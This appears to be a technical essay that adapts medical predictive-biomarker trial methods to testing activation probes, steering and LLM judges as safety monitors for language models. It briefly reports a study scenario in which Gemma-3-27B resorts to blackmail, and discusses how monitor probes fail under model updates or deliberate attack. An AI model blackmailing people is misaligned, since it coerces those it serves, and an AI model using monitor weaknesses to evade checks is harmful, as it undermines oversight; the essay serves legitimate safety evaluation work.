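Most trials are only large enough to detect the overall effect. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found that a trial with 80% power for the overall effect has 29% power for an interaction of the same size. For an interaction half that size, the power is about 10%. When power is this low, only an overestimate of the interaction can reach significance. At 10% power, the significant estimates average more than three times the true interaction. If a small trial finds a large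 interaction, a repeat of the study will therefore probably find a smaller one.

### What each trial design can show

Researchers can build a marker into a trial in several ways:

| Design | How patients enter | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-stratified | Researchers measure the marker in everyone and randomise within each marker group | The effect in each group, and so the interaction | Small interactions, unless the trial is very large |
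| Enrichment | Researchers randomise only marker-positive patients | Whether the treatment works in those patients | Whether it also works in everyone else |
| Marker-strategy | Researchers randomise patients to marker-guided or unguided treatment | Whether using the marker improves outcomes | Whether the gain comes from the marker or from wider use of the better drug |
| Stored samples | Researchers measure the marker after an ordinary randomised trial | The interaction, if enough samples survive | Whether the result will repeat |

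An enrichment trial avoids giving patients a drug that probably won't help them, but finding eligible patients can require a lot of screening. The vemurafenib trial screened 2,107 people with melanoma to enrol 675 with the right mutation (Polley, Korn and Freidlin, 2019, *Phase III Precision Medicine Clinical Trial Designs*).

Even a trial that includes both groups can mislead if researchers test the drug in marker-positive patients and then in the whole population, but not separately in marker-negative patients. A large benefit in marker-positive patients can raise the average for everyone. Polley and colleagues calculated that when a drug doesn't help marker-negative patients, such a trial would still recommend it to them 69% of the time if half of all patients are marker-positive, and 40% of the time if a quarter are. A design that tests marker-negative patients separately kept this error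 at 2.5%.

The marker-strategy design seems closest to what a doctor wants to know, but Han and colleagues show that its usual analysis can miss a predictive marker or wrongly suggest that a marker is predictive. In their first example, a fifth of patients carry the marker. The standard treatment works for 40% of patients with or without it, while a new drug works for 80% of carriers and 50% of the others. The marker is predictive because the new drug raises the response rate by 40 percentage points in carriers and only 10 in the others. In the guided arm, carriers get the new drug and the rest get the standard treatment. In the unguided arm, patients get one of the two treatments at random. The response rate is 48% in both arms, so the trial would miss the marker.

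In the second example, the new drug works for only 10% of patients, whatever their marker status. The guided arm has a higher response rate than the unguided arm (34% versus 25%) only because it gives this inferior drug to a fifth of its patients instead of half, but the difference makes the marker look useful.

In both examples, giving everyone the better of the two treatments would produce a higher response rate (56% and 40%) than the guided arm. The unguided arm should therefore receive the best fixed treatment, not a random mixture. Han and colleagues instead propose measuring the marker in both arms and applying the interaction test to the four cells. In one of their simulations, this raised the power to detect a predictive marker from 33.5% to 88.8%.

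*Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* (Gosho, Nagashima and Sato, 2012) describes a marker-strategy trial in lung cancer in which all patients in the unguided arm received the same standard treatment, docetaxel and cisplatin. In the guided arm, patients whose tumours had high levels of ERCC1, a DNA-repair marker, received gemcitabine in place of cisplatin. A better result in the guided arm could mean that ERCC1 identified the right patients for gemcitabine, or that gemcitabine would have been better for everybody. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations because nobody with low ERCC1 received gemcitabine.

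Analysing stored samples is the cheapest way to properly test for an interaction, and researchers established the role of KRAS this way. McShane considers the evidence strong if the samples come from a randomised trial and the researchers fix their analysis plan beforehand. *Predictors of Benefit* adds that a second trial should confirm the result.

### Testing whether the best treatment changes

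A significant interaction can still be only quantitative. In 1985, the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the standard test for a qualitative interaction, in which the treatment helps some groups and harms others. For each marker group, the researcher divides the treatment effect by its standard error and squares the result. The researcher then adds up the squares separately for the groups the treatment helped and the groups it harmed. The test statistic is the smaller total. With two groups, it must exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the treatment must help one group and harm the other by at least 1.65 standard errors each.

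In the invented trial, the treatment helped both groups, so the smaller total is zero. Suppose instead that it had raised the failure rate of low-marker patients from 40% to 50%. The interaction would then be 30 points, with a p-value of about 0.002. But the 10-point harm has a standard error of 7, so the Gail–Simon statistic is only 2.04, with a p-value of about 0.08. The trial would provide strong evidence that the effect depends on the marker, but much weaker evidence that the treatment harms anyone.

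If a treatment has side effects, researchers can apply the same test to the net benefit in each group.

### Cut-offs and markers chosen after the fact

These p-values are valid only if researchers chose the marker and its cut-off before they saw the outcomes. In McShane's example, a useless marker tested in four separate subgroups has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one significant result. With twenty independent tests, the chance would be 64%. Many markers are continuous measurements, so researchers can also try one cut-off after another until the p-value drops below 0.05.

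A simple way to guard against a cut-off that looks good only by chance is to choose it in one set of patients and test it in another. The pembrolizumab researchers set the 50% threshold for PD-L1 in about a third of their 496 patients and checked it in the rest, though this does not make up for the missing control group. For trials that begin without an established cut-off, Jiang, Freidlin and Simon (2007), in *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design*, proposed a procedure that searches for one and adjusts the significance level to account for the search.

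Researchers who don't yet have a marker can use the adaptive signature design, which Gosho and colleagues describe. They first test the drug in all patients at a significance level of 0.04. If the result isn't significant, they use half the patients to find a marker, then test the drug in the marker-positive patients in the other half at 0.01. The two levels add up to the usual 0.05.

Markers that combine many measurements are more prone to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Dobbin and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that distinguishes people of European descent from Nigerians by their gene activity. The model appeared to be 100% accurate when the researchers tuned and evaluated it on the same people, but 95% accurate when they kept the two steps apart. They recommend fixing every detail of such a model and then testing it on different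 patients from a different clinic, because even careful testing within one dataset cannot reveal problems that affect the whole dataset.

### Markers found by machine learning

Researchers can use machine learning to search thousands of measurements for a predictive marker, but few markers found this way have reached patients. In *Discovery of predictive biomarkers for cancer therapy through computational approaches*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to candidates that fail to replicate in new data.

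The predictive biomarker modeling framework (PBMF), a recent method from AstraZeneca, trains a neural network to sort patients into marker-positive and marker-negative groups. Training rewards a large difference in survival between the groups among treated patients and penalises a difference among controls. Its developers call this contrastive learning. A purely prognostic marker would score poorly because survival would differ between the groups among controls as well as treated patients.

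However, the PBMF's scoring would reject the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's example of a predictive marker. Patients with that marker do worse than others on the control treatment but equally well on the new drug, so the marker separates the controls and not the treated patients.

To limit overfitting, the PBMF averages many networks, each trained on a random part of the data, but irrelevant measurements can still reduce its performance. On simulated trials with three informative measurements, the PBMF scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and an older method called virtual twins scored 0.86. Adding 37 measurements of pure noise lowered both scores to about 0.65. Activation vectors have far more entries than these trials had measurements, so searching them for predictive markers would face the same problem on a larger scale.

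The developers also tried both methods on two real trials that compared the immunotherapy atezolizumab with chemotherapy in lung cancer. Each method found a marker in the smaller trial, POPLAR, and the developers then applied it unchanged to the larger one, OAK. The table gives hazard ratios for death, with values below 1 favouring atezolizumab:

| Method | POPLAR, marker-positive | POPLAR, marker-negative | OAK, marker-positive | OAK, marker-negative |
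|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual twins | 0.38 | 1.14 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| PBMF | 0.33 | 2.23 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The virtual-twins marker failed validation. In the POPLAR trial, atezolizumab appeared to help only the marker-positive patients, and the published confidence intervals imply an interaction p-value below 0.001. But the method had picked the marker because it showed a large difference in benefit among those same patients. In the OAK trial, the marker-negative patients benefited slightly more.

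The PBMF marker did better, but not as well as its developers concluded. They reported that it had generalised because atezolizumab clearly extended survival in OAK's marker-positive patients (p = 0.00001) but not in the marker-negative patients (p = 0.22). This is the "works in one group only" fallacy again, since the confidence intervals imply an interaction p-value of about 0.14, which is compatible with an equal benefit in both groups.

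The developers then simplified the PBMF marker into a short decision tree based on tumour size, tumour DNA in the blood and mutations in five genes. Its hazard ratios in OAK were 0.55 and 0.86, and the interaction p-value works out at about 0.02. This is better evidence, but the developers had by then tested both versions of the marker in OAK, so confirming the tree would require a third trial.

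## How can the same test be run on a language model?

To test a marker on a language model, a developer can run each input several times with an intervention and several times without it, then check whether the change in the failure rate depends on the marker. This method, called paired replay, can measure the effect on a single input because the model can answer the same question again with no trace of its first answer. In most experiments the effect on one individual is unobservable, as Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that nobody can undo a medical treatment to take another independent sample.

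No published study appears to have run this test with activations as the marker and safety interventions as the treatments, although several have used parts of it.

### How precisely replay measures an effect

The effect on one input is its failure rate without the intervention minus its failure rate with it. Both rates are estimates, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If p₀ and p₁ are the two failure rates and the developer runs each condition 20 times, then:

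standard error = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/20 + p₁(1 − p₁)/20)

With 20 runs per condition and both failure rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is about 16 percentage points. Steering may therefore not have helped an input that fails 12 times out of 20 without it and 8 times out of 20 with it. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 200 runs per condition.

The interaction is easier to measure than the effect on any single input, because errors partly cancel across inputs. In the invented trial of 400 patients, the interaction was 10 points with a standard error of 9.6. Suppose a developer instead replays 400 unrelated inputs, 200 at each marker value, with 20 runs per condition. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 30 points among inputs with the same marker value, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, which would make the same 10-point interaction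 clearly significant. Wang reports a comparable gain for HumanEval, a real test of 164 coding problems. Two models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 points if the analyst compares them problem by problem and averages over repeated answers.

With a fixed number of runs, a developer can estimate the interaction more precisely by testing new inputs than by repeating old ones. Repeats reduce only the error from randomness in the model's answers, while new inputs also reduce the error from the choice of inputs. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds. Repeats are useful when suitable inputs are scarce or when the effects on individual inputs matter.

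Miller advises against removing the sampling noise by setting the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) to zero, because this changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Its average score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero, where it always gives the more likely answer.

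Zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical replies either. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) ran three small models at zero temperature and changed only how many prompts the hardware processed together. In a common 16-bit number format, rounding differences made 25% of paired runs diverge by the twentieth token. Classifications from probes reading the end of the prompt changed in only 0.076% of cases across all the hardware settings and number formats. A marker read from the prompt therefore barely changes between runs, but a single pair of replies can differ for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

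### Failed runs often succeed on a second try

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, used paired replay on systems in which several AI agents share a task. They restored each run to the moment of a local error, then let it continue either unchanged or with a correction. The table shows how often originally failed runs succeeded for one of these systems, MathChat, on two sets of questions:

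| Questions | Continued unchanged | Continued with a correction | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMPlus (maths) | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 points (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 1.0% | 42.0% | 41.0 points (28.6 to 53.8) |

Without the unchanged runs, the correction would have looked slightly more useful on GSMPlus than on MMLU.

The recovery rate is harder to interpret when an input fails only half the time, because the input has no settled outcome to recover from. If a developer selects inputs that failed in one set of runs and uses the same runs as the baseline, any input that failed by chance will appear to benefit from the intervention. The developer can avoid this by classifying inputs with one batch of untreated runs and measuring the effect against a second batch. Separate batches are also needed to test whether a marker helps predict benefit beyond what the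 known risk of failure already predicts, because an error in the untreated failure rate would otherwise distort both the estimated risk and the estimated benefit.

### A protocol

The steps below apply medical standards to language models. Each has a precedent in medicine or model evaluation, but no published study appears to have followed all of them.

1. Freeze the marker, the layer and token it comes from, its cut-off, the interventions and the definition of failure.
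2. Read the activations before any intervention begins.
3. Replay every input under no action, each intervention and a sham.
4. Estimate the interaction on inputs that played no part in building the marker or the interventions.
5. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole families of related prompts.
6. Correct for every layer, marker and intervention tried.
7. Compare the marker with one built from the text alone.
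8. Repeat the test on a new source of inputs and on each new version of the model.

With two interventions, a sham and no action, 400 inputs and 20 runs per condition would mean generating and judging 32,000 replies.

### Freezing and reading the marker

Freezing the plan before testing matters because activations offer many places to look for a signal. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) preregistered a plan for a probe to detect paths a model had not chosen in a symbolic task, then evaluated the probe once on sealed test data. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. Sion ran further experiments afterwards but labelled them exploratory. Without a registered plan, a team could have searched for a better layer and reported only that one.

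Setting a cut-off also requires enough data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a cut-off that, with 95% confidence, flags no more than 5% of such cases. One of Gao's four datasets had only 23 available, so Gao set no cut-off for it. The same minimum would apply to a selection rule meant to guarantee that most harmless inputs are left alone.

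The natural place to read the marker is the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *PRISM* (2026), a study of unsafe tool calls, reads it there and uses separate validation data to choose the layer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its software mistakenly kept recording after the model had started to answer, which leaked information about the output into the probe. If one of the interventions is an added instruction, the developer should read the marker from the prompt without that instruction, because adding it would change the marker.

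*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) forecasts whether steering will work by comparing activations from early in the reply with and without steering. Its score is a response marker rather than a predictive one, because it can only be measured once steering has been applied.

### What a sham adds

A sham intervention serves as the placebo. For steering, the usual sham is a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, which disturbs the activations equally but has no intended meaning. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another, compared with no steering. At the first strength, the intended direction had a much larger effect, moving the behaviour 23.7 points up or 17.8 points down relative to the random direction, depending on its sign.

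A single random direction may be unrepresentative. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three, and none had any effect at moderate strength, but one partly suppressed the model's refusals at a very large strength. Averaging the effects of several random directions, at the strength the developer plans to use, reduces this problem.

Other interventions need their own shams. A neutral sentence of similar length could replace a safety instruction, and an irrelevant passage could replace a retrieved one, but refusal has no obvious sham.

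Shams matter for the interaction as well as for the average effect. Some inputs may be so fragile that any push to the activations changes the answer. A marker of fragility would seem to predict the benefit of steering when steering is compared with no action, but not when it is compared with the sham. A deployer could still use such a marker, since users care about the outcome, not its cause, but it would give no reason to prefer this steering vector to another.

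A good sham cannot show that steering changes what it was meant to change. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions and then reassigned the option letters. On their main dataset, steering mostly favoured the letter that had originally stood for the target answer, even when that letter now stood for something else. They found this after subtracting the average effect of five random directions. The held-out inputs should therefore vary in format as well as content.

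### Estimating the interaction from paired runs

Replay simplifies the regression. In the medical version, the failure rate is β₀ + β₁T + β₂M + β₃(T × M), where T marks treatment and M the marker. Subtracting the treated rate (T = 1) from the untreated rate (T = 0) for the same input gives:

benefit = −β₁ − β₃M

The marker's prognostic value, β₂, cancels out because each input serves as its own control. The developer can calculate the benefit for each held-out input and fit a line of benefit against the marker, whose slope is the interaction. To compare two interventions directly, the developer replaces the untreated rate with the rate under the second intervention.

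The uncertainty of the slope depends on how many independent inputs there are, and prompts often come in families. Ten rewordings of one dangerous request are closer to one observation than to ten. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. A simple way to allow for families is the bootstrap. The developer draws whole families at random with replacement, keeping all 40 or so runs of each input, until the sample has as many families as the original. The developer then recalculates the slope and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the slopes form the confidence interval.

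Each family must also be entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in one published test set for refusals also appeared in the training set.

Holm's method is a standard way to correct for trying several markers or layers. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With 32 layers and two interventions, there are 64 tests, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0008. The correction can change a conclusion even with few tests. At one steering strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the confidence intervals for both directions excluded zero, but both corrected p-values were 0.055. Choosing one layer on separate data, as *PRISM* does, avoids most of this correction.

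### Text baselines and repeat tests

A model calculates its activations from its input, so they cannot contain information about the outcome that the full input lacks, a result Gao states formally. Activations may still make that information much easier to extract, and comparing them with a text classifier measures this advantage. The comparison is fair only if the probe and the text classifier get the same training inputs and the same effort. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), for example, tunes its text classifiers by the same rule as its probes. In an interaction test, the developer would train the text classifier to predict benefit, add its score to the regression, and check whether the activation marker still has a slope.

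Existing standards for probes suggest what a repeat test might require. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) trains probes on four categories of harm and requires an AUROC of at least 0.75 on two others. It also requires that rewording the requests lower the AUROC by less than 15 points. Those thresholds apply to detection, but for a predictive marker, the interaction between the marker and the intervention must hold when the inputs change.

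The cut-off also needs rechecking. On one of Gao's test sets, cut-offs meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20%.

Model updates cause a further problem. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes lost accuracy when the model received further training, and that retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. The information was still in the activations, but in a different direction. The damage varies. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that one frozen probe's false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two after an update. A steering vector is also a direction in the activations, so an update could plausibly weaken both the marker and the treatment. After an update, a developer should retrain both if necessary, freeze them again and rerun the test.

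### The average effect is not the effect on each input

A successful test shows that inputs with a high marker value benefit more on average, and the average can hide a lot. In the invented trial, treatment cut the failure rate in the high-marker group from 60% to 40%. If the treatment were steering and the patients were prompts, the group might look like this:

| Share of high-marker inputs | Failure rate, no action | Failure rate, steering | Effect |
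|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 25% | 50 points better |
| 40% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 points worse |
| All | 60% | 40% | 20 points better |

Statisticians call the 20 points a conditional average treatment effect, meaning the average effect when the marker is high. Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, warn that people sometimes present such averages as individual effects, although the two can differ even in sign. They study state laws and can observe only one outcome per state, so they can offer little more than bounds on the individual effects.

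Replaying each input 20 times per condition can reveal the split. Sampling noise alone would give the measured effects in this group a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, but the actual figure would be about 39, which shows that the effect of steering varies widely among these inputs. A better marker could therefore prevent more failures, because steering only the first kind of input would lower the group's failure rate from 40% to 30%.

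A deployed system cannot normally replay a user's request dozens of times and have someone judge every reply, so it has to act on the average result for inputs with the same marker value. When nothing else is known, steering every high-marker input is the right decision, even though it is the wrong treatment for two in five of them.

Rubinstein and colleagues add that a difference between groups is only an association. Even if steering works better on inputs with high marker values, raising the marker might not make steering work better, because the marker may only be correlated with whatever makes an input respond to steering.

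### How a judge can create a false interaction

Another language model often decides whether each reply failed, and it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of good replies it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for failures reads:

judged failure rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

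If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every marker value and intervention, its errors shrink every measured effect by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true 20-point benefit is measured as 17 points whatever the marker value, so the errors don't create a false interaction between marker and intervention.

Now suppose that steering makes harmful replies to high-marker prompts sound cautious, so that the judge catches only 60% of those failures. Its accuracy elsewhere stays the same, and steering works equally well at both marker values:

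| | Low marker value | High marker value |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate, no action | 50% | 50% |
| True failure rate, steering | 30% | 30% |
| Judged failure rate, no action | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Judged failure rate, steering | 30.5% | 21.5% |
| Judged reduction | 17 points | 26 points |

The judge's errors have created a 9-point interaction, and more runs would only make it look more certain. Such errors can also create an interaction even if the judge scores steered and unsteered replies the same way. If it caught 60% of failures on high-marker prompts both with and without steering, the 20-point benefit would look like 11 points on those prompts and 17 points on the others.

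A judge's high overall accuracy does little to prevent bias in the comparison, because the bias depends on how the judge's errors differ between conditions (*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 2026). In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge recognises good answers three percentage points less often when they come from the changed system, which makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25 points.

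Hiding the condition from the judge doesn't solve this, because the replies still differ. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) notes that a judge that treats two versions of a system identically on every task can still have a different overall error rate for each, if one version solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies and correct the judged rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

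corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For steered high-marker prompts, this gives (0.215 − 0.05)/0.55, or 30%, which is the true rate. The correction must use the judge's sensitivity for that cell. Using the 90% sensitivity from the other cells would give 19%. An interaction test therefore needs human labels from every combination of marker value and condition. Even a hundred labelled failures per cell would only pin down a sensitivity near 90% to within about 6 points, so judge error could still produce a small apparent interaction.

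### The nearest existing tests

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* comes closest in design. It ran 1,872 tasks on four models, changing one part of the system at a time and repeating most configurations three times. For some pairs of interventions, it estimated the interaction, which is how much one intervention changes the effect of the other. For one small model answering questions by searching Wikipedia, written instructions lowered the score by 22.8 points with minimal supporting software, but raised it by 1.7 points when the software reported errors back to the model. The interaction was 24.4 points, with an interval from 19.1 to 29.8.

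The study also labeled each failure by type and froze the labels before checking which fix had worked. For failures in carrying out a task, better supporting software beat the average of the other fixes by 9.6 points (interval 4.8 to 13.9). For failures to follow a procedure, the expected fix, written instructions, had no clear advantage. These figures compare fixes within one type of failure, so they don't test whether a fix's advantage differs between types, as an interaction test would. The labels also come from records of the failed run, so a system could use them only after a first attempt had failed.

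*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) fits a regression much like the medical one, with an interaction term and Holm's correction, and accounts for repeated runs of the same problem. The researchers inserted confidence ratings into a model's reasoning and measured how often the model corrected its mistakes, with and without an instruction to recheck steps rated low. Without a rating or the instruction, between 3.0% and 21.4% of the mistakes disappeared on a rerun, depending on the model. With low ratings and the instruction, between 9.4% and 38.5% did. The researchers set both the ratings and the instruction, so the regression tests how two treatments combine. To test a marker, they would have to replace the rating with a score read from the model's own activations.

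## Do activations forecast what the model will do, or only describe the request?

Activations can forecast what a model will do, but some probes that seem to do this mostly detect the type of request. Harmful requests get unsafe replies more often than harmless ones do, so a probe that detects harmful requests will also forecast unsafe replies to some extent. However, its forecasts will be poor if the model refuses most harmful requests without any intervention.

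### Harmful requests often get safe replies

*Latent Safety Probes* trains two probes on activations from prompts, one to estimate whether a request is harmful and the other to estimate whether the reply will be unsafe. In one example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declines. The first probe gave a score of 0.998 and the second gave 0.069. Both were right, but a system that acted on the first score would have intervened even though the model was about to refuse anyway.

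Models often do not comply with prompts labeled malicious. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 usable replies. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies complied with a malicious request. The prompt and reply labels agreed 50.46% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Definitions explain part of the gap, because two of the four prompt sources used "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, not for harmful requests in general.

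The outcome also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 did so from only one model and 18 from all seven. A label attached to the prompt can't capture such differences, but activations might, since they come from the model that is about to answer.

Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five text classifiers to recognise harmful replies. When the classifiers saw only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges flagged by four of them were safe. Seeing the reply made all five more accurate, and they reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance after seeing only the first 30% of it. The prompt-only results may be too pessimistic because the researchers trained the classifiers on prompts and replies together.

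### Forecasting the reply among harmful requests

A follow-up experiment in *Latent Safety Probes* directly tested whether activations could forecast the reply. The researchers gave each of four models 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. A reply counted as unsafe if at least three of four judge models classified it that way. Some requests appeared more than once, so the researchers kept all copies of each request in the same split, either training or test.

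| Model | Unsafe replies out of 1,000 | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |

The last column is more informative. A probe could separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly but give every harmful request the same score. If every unsafe reply follows a harmful request, this probe would rank Llama's 49 unsafe cases above all 500 harmless requests and level with the other 451 harmful ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be (500 + 225.5)/951, or 0.76, for Llama, and 0.80 for Mistral. Among harmful requests alone, it would be 0.5.

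The real probes scored between 0.810 and 0.973 among harmful requests, so they did more than recognise harm. They may still have relied on finer differences between requests, such as topics on which the model is lax. They would then still be forecasting the model's behaviour, but a text classifier might be able to do the same.

These estimates rest on few unsafe replies. For Qwen, the 95% interval around the overall AUROC runs from 0.807 to 0.947. The AUROC also depended on the prompt format. For Llama, it was 0.983 with the usual chat format and 0.808 with plain text. The change of format also changed Llama's replies, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to the activations.

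Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used only harmful prompts in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, so simply recognizing harm could not explain their probe's forecasts. They trained the probe on activations from the reasoning that some models write out before answering. They scored forecasts by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe scored 69 to 74 on three sets of prompts, while the best method that read the reasoning as text scored 52 to 65. The probe also did better than human annotators on a sample of 60 cases.

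The probe's advantage was less clear for two other models. It still had the highest F1, but when Chan and colleagues measured precision and recall across all thresholds, a text classifier did slightly better on one model and clearly better on the other.

### The probe's advantage depends on the comparison

The main part of *Latent Safety Probes* is an audit of older probes against a list of eleven checks. Eight concern prediction. Besides the tests on new harm categories and reworded requests, they require that:

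- the probe beats a classifier that sees only the model's input embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) by at least 10 points;
- its AUROC stays at 0.70 or above on real users' conversations;
- its AUROC falls to about 0.5 when the researchers shuffle the training labels;
- its performance holds up when safe and unsafe examples have similar lengths.

The remaining prediction checks cover the quality of the training data and the choice of layer. Two more test whether the probe has found a cause of the behaviour, and the last measures resistance to attack but has no pass mark. The older probes fully passed five of the eight prediction checks and partly passed the other three. All four model families failed one of the causal checks, which requires three methods of measuring an intervention's effect to agree. Probes that forecast well on ordinary inputs can still fail badly under deliberate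 attack.

How good the older probes looked also depended on what the researchers compared them with. In one scenario, they beat a detector that searches replies for refusal phrases by 0.385 AUROC on average. But that detector did worse than chance on all the instruction-tuned models, so beating it meant little. Comparisons with safety judges, which are models trained to spot harmful text, gave a different picture:

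| Task | Probe | Combined score of three judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a harmful request | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| Identify an unsafe reply | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.842 |

The researchers had trained these probes to recognise harmful requests, which explains why the probes did so much better at the first task. In the second task, the judges had the advantage of reading the reply, so a score close to theirs is respectable. However, the researchers chose both the type of probe and the best single judge after seeing the results, so small differences in the table mean little.

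A coding error initially reversed one judge's scores, which made the probe for Qwen look 0.818 better than the judge at recognising harmful requests. After correction, the probe's advantage was 0.030.

In another scenario, where the model adopted different personas, the length of Llama's reply identified the outcome almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, while the probe scored 0.728. Length can't replace an early forecast, because it isn't known until the model has written the reply. But a probe could score well in such a scenario just by predicting whether the reply will be long or short. On the other three models, length scored between 0.64 and 0.71, and only Mistral's probe did better, by 2.5 points.

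### Three probes that did not forecast actions

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) reports three negative results on whether readings from activations can predict a harmful action before a model takes it.

The first concerned a direction in the activations that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000. It was useless as an alarm, because the score never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply that the researchers had begun for it, or at any of 143 other points just before the model's turn.

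The second result comes from probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B, again at the end of an unsafe opening. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999). The best forecast of what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, but it was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of the six pairings of subject areas, a probe trained on one area gave no improvement in the other.

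The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, their activations were indistinguishable until the text differed, so a reading taken before that point couldn't predict which version would end in blackmail. Steering with the emotion directions changed the model's behaviour, but so did steering with unrelated directions, such as cats and weather, which weakened the case that the emotions were responsible.

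Activations that only describe the situation can still be a useful prognostic marker, because a marker can forecast an outcome without causing it. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports that activations forecast an AI agent's failure at simulated household tasks three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The agent might already have been stuck when the forecast was made, in which case recognising its situation would be enough to predict the failure. To check that the probe was not just relying on the step number, the researchers removed all linear information about that number from the activations, and the AUROC was still at least 0.939. The forecast also worked on types of task not in the training data.

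### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the difference in training labels. The successful probes in *Latent Safety Probes* were trained on judged replies from the same model. The Qwen direction that Fomin and colleagues tested came from contrasting two versions of a model, so its construction did not link it to the outcome of any particular prompt.

The studies also differ in how closely the test data resembled the training data. The follow-up in *Latent Safety Probes* held out individual requests for testing, but they came from the same pool as the training requests. It fixed two problems in the older audit, where the same request could appear in both sets and the numbers attached to the test items were correlated with the labels. Fomin and colleagues ran a harder test by applying their probes to a different subject area.

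The probes' ability to recognise harmful requests seems to transfer fairly well. Probes from the follow-up scored 0.873 to 0.886 on 800 requests from Aegis, a separate safety dataset, while a text classifier trained on the same data scored 0.607. But the labels in this test described the requests, so the test didn't measure how well forecasts of replies transfer.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) did test that in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They trained probes on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and used them to forecast harmful replies to prompts from another, Aegis. The AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.88 for five models but only 0.31 and 0.46 for two versions of Gemma 4, which is worse than guessing. Classifiers that used the probe's scores over time and had some training on Aegis reached 0.85 to 0.93 across all seven models, so the activations did contain useful information about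 the new prompts.

### Evidence before the last token

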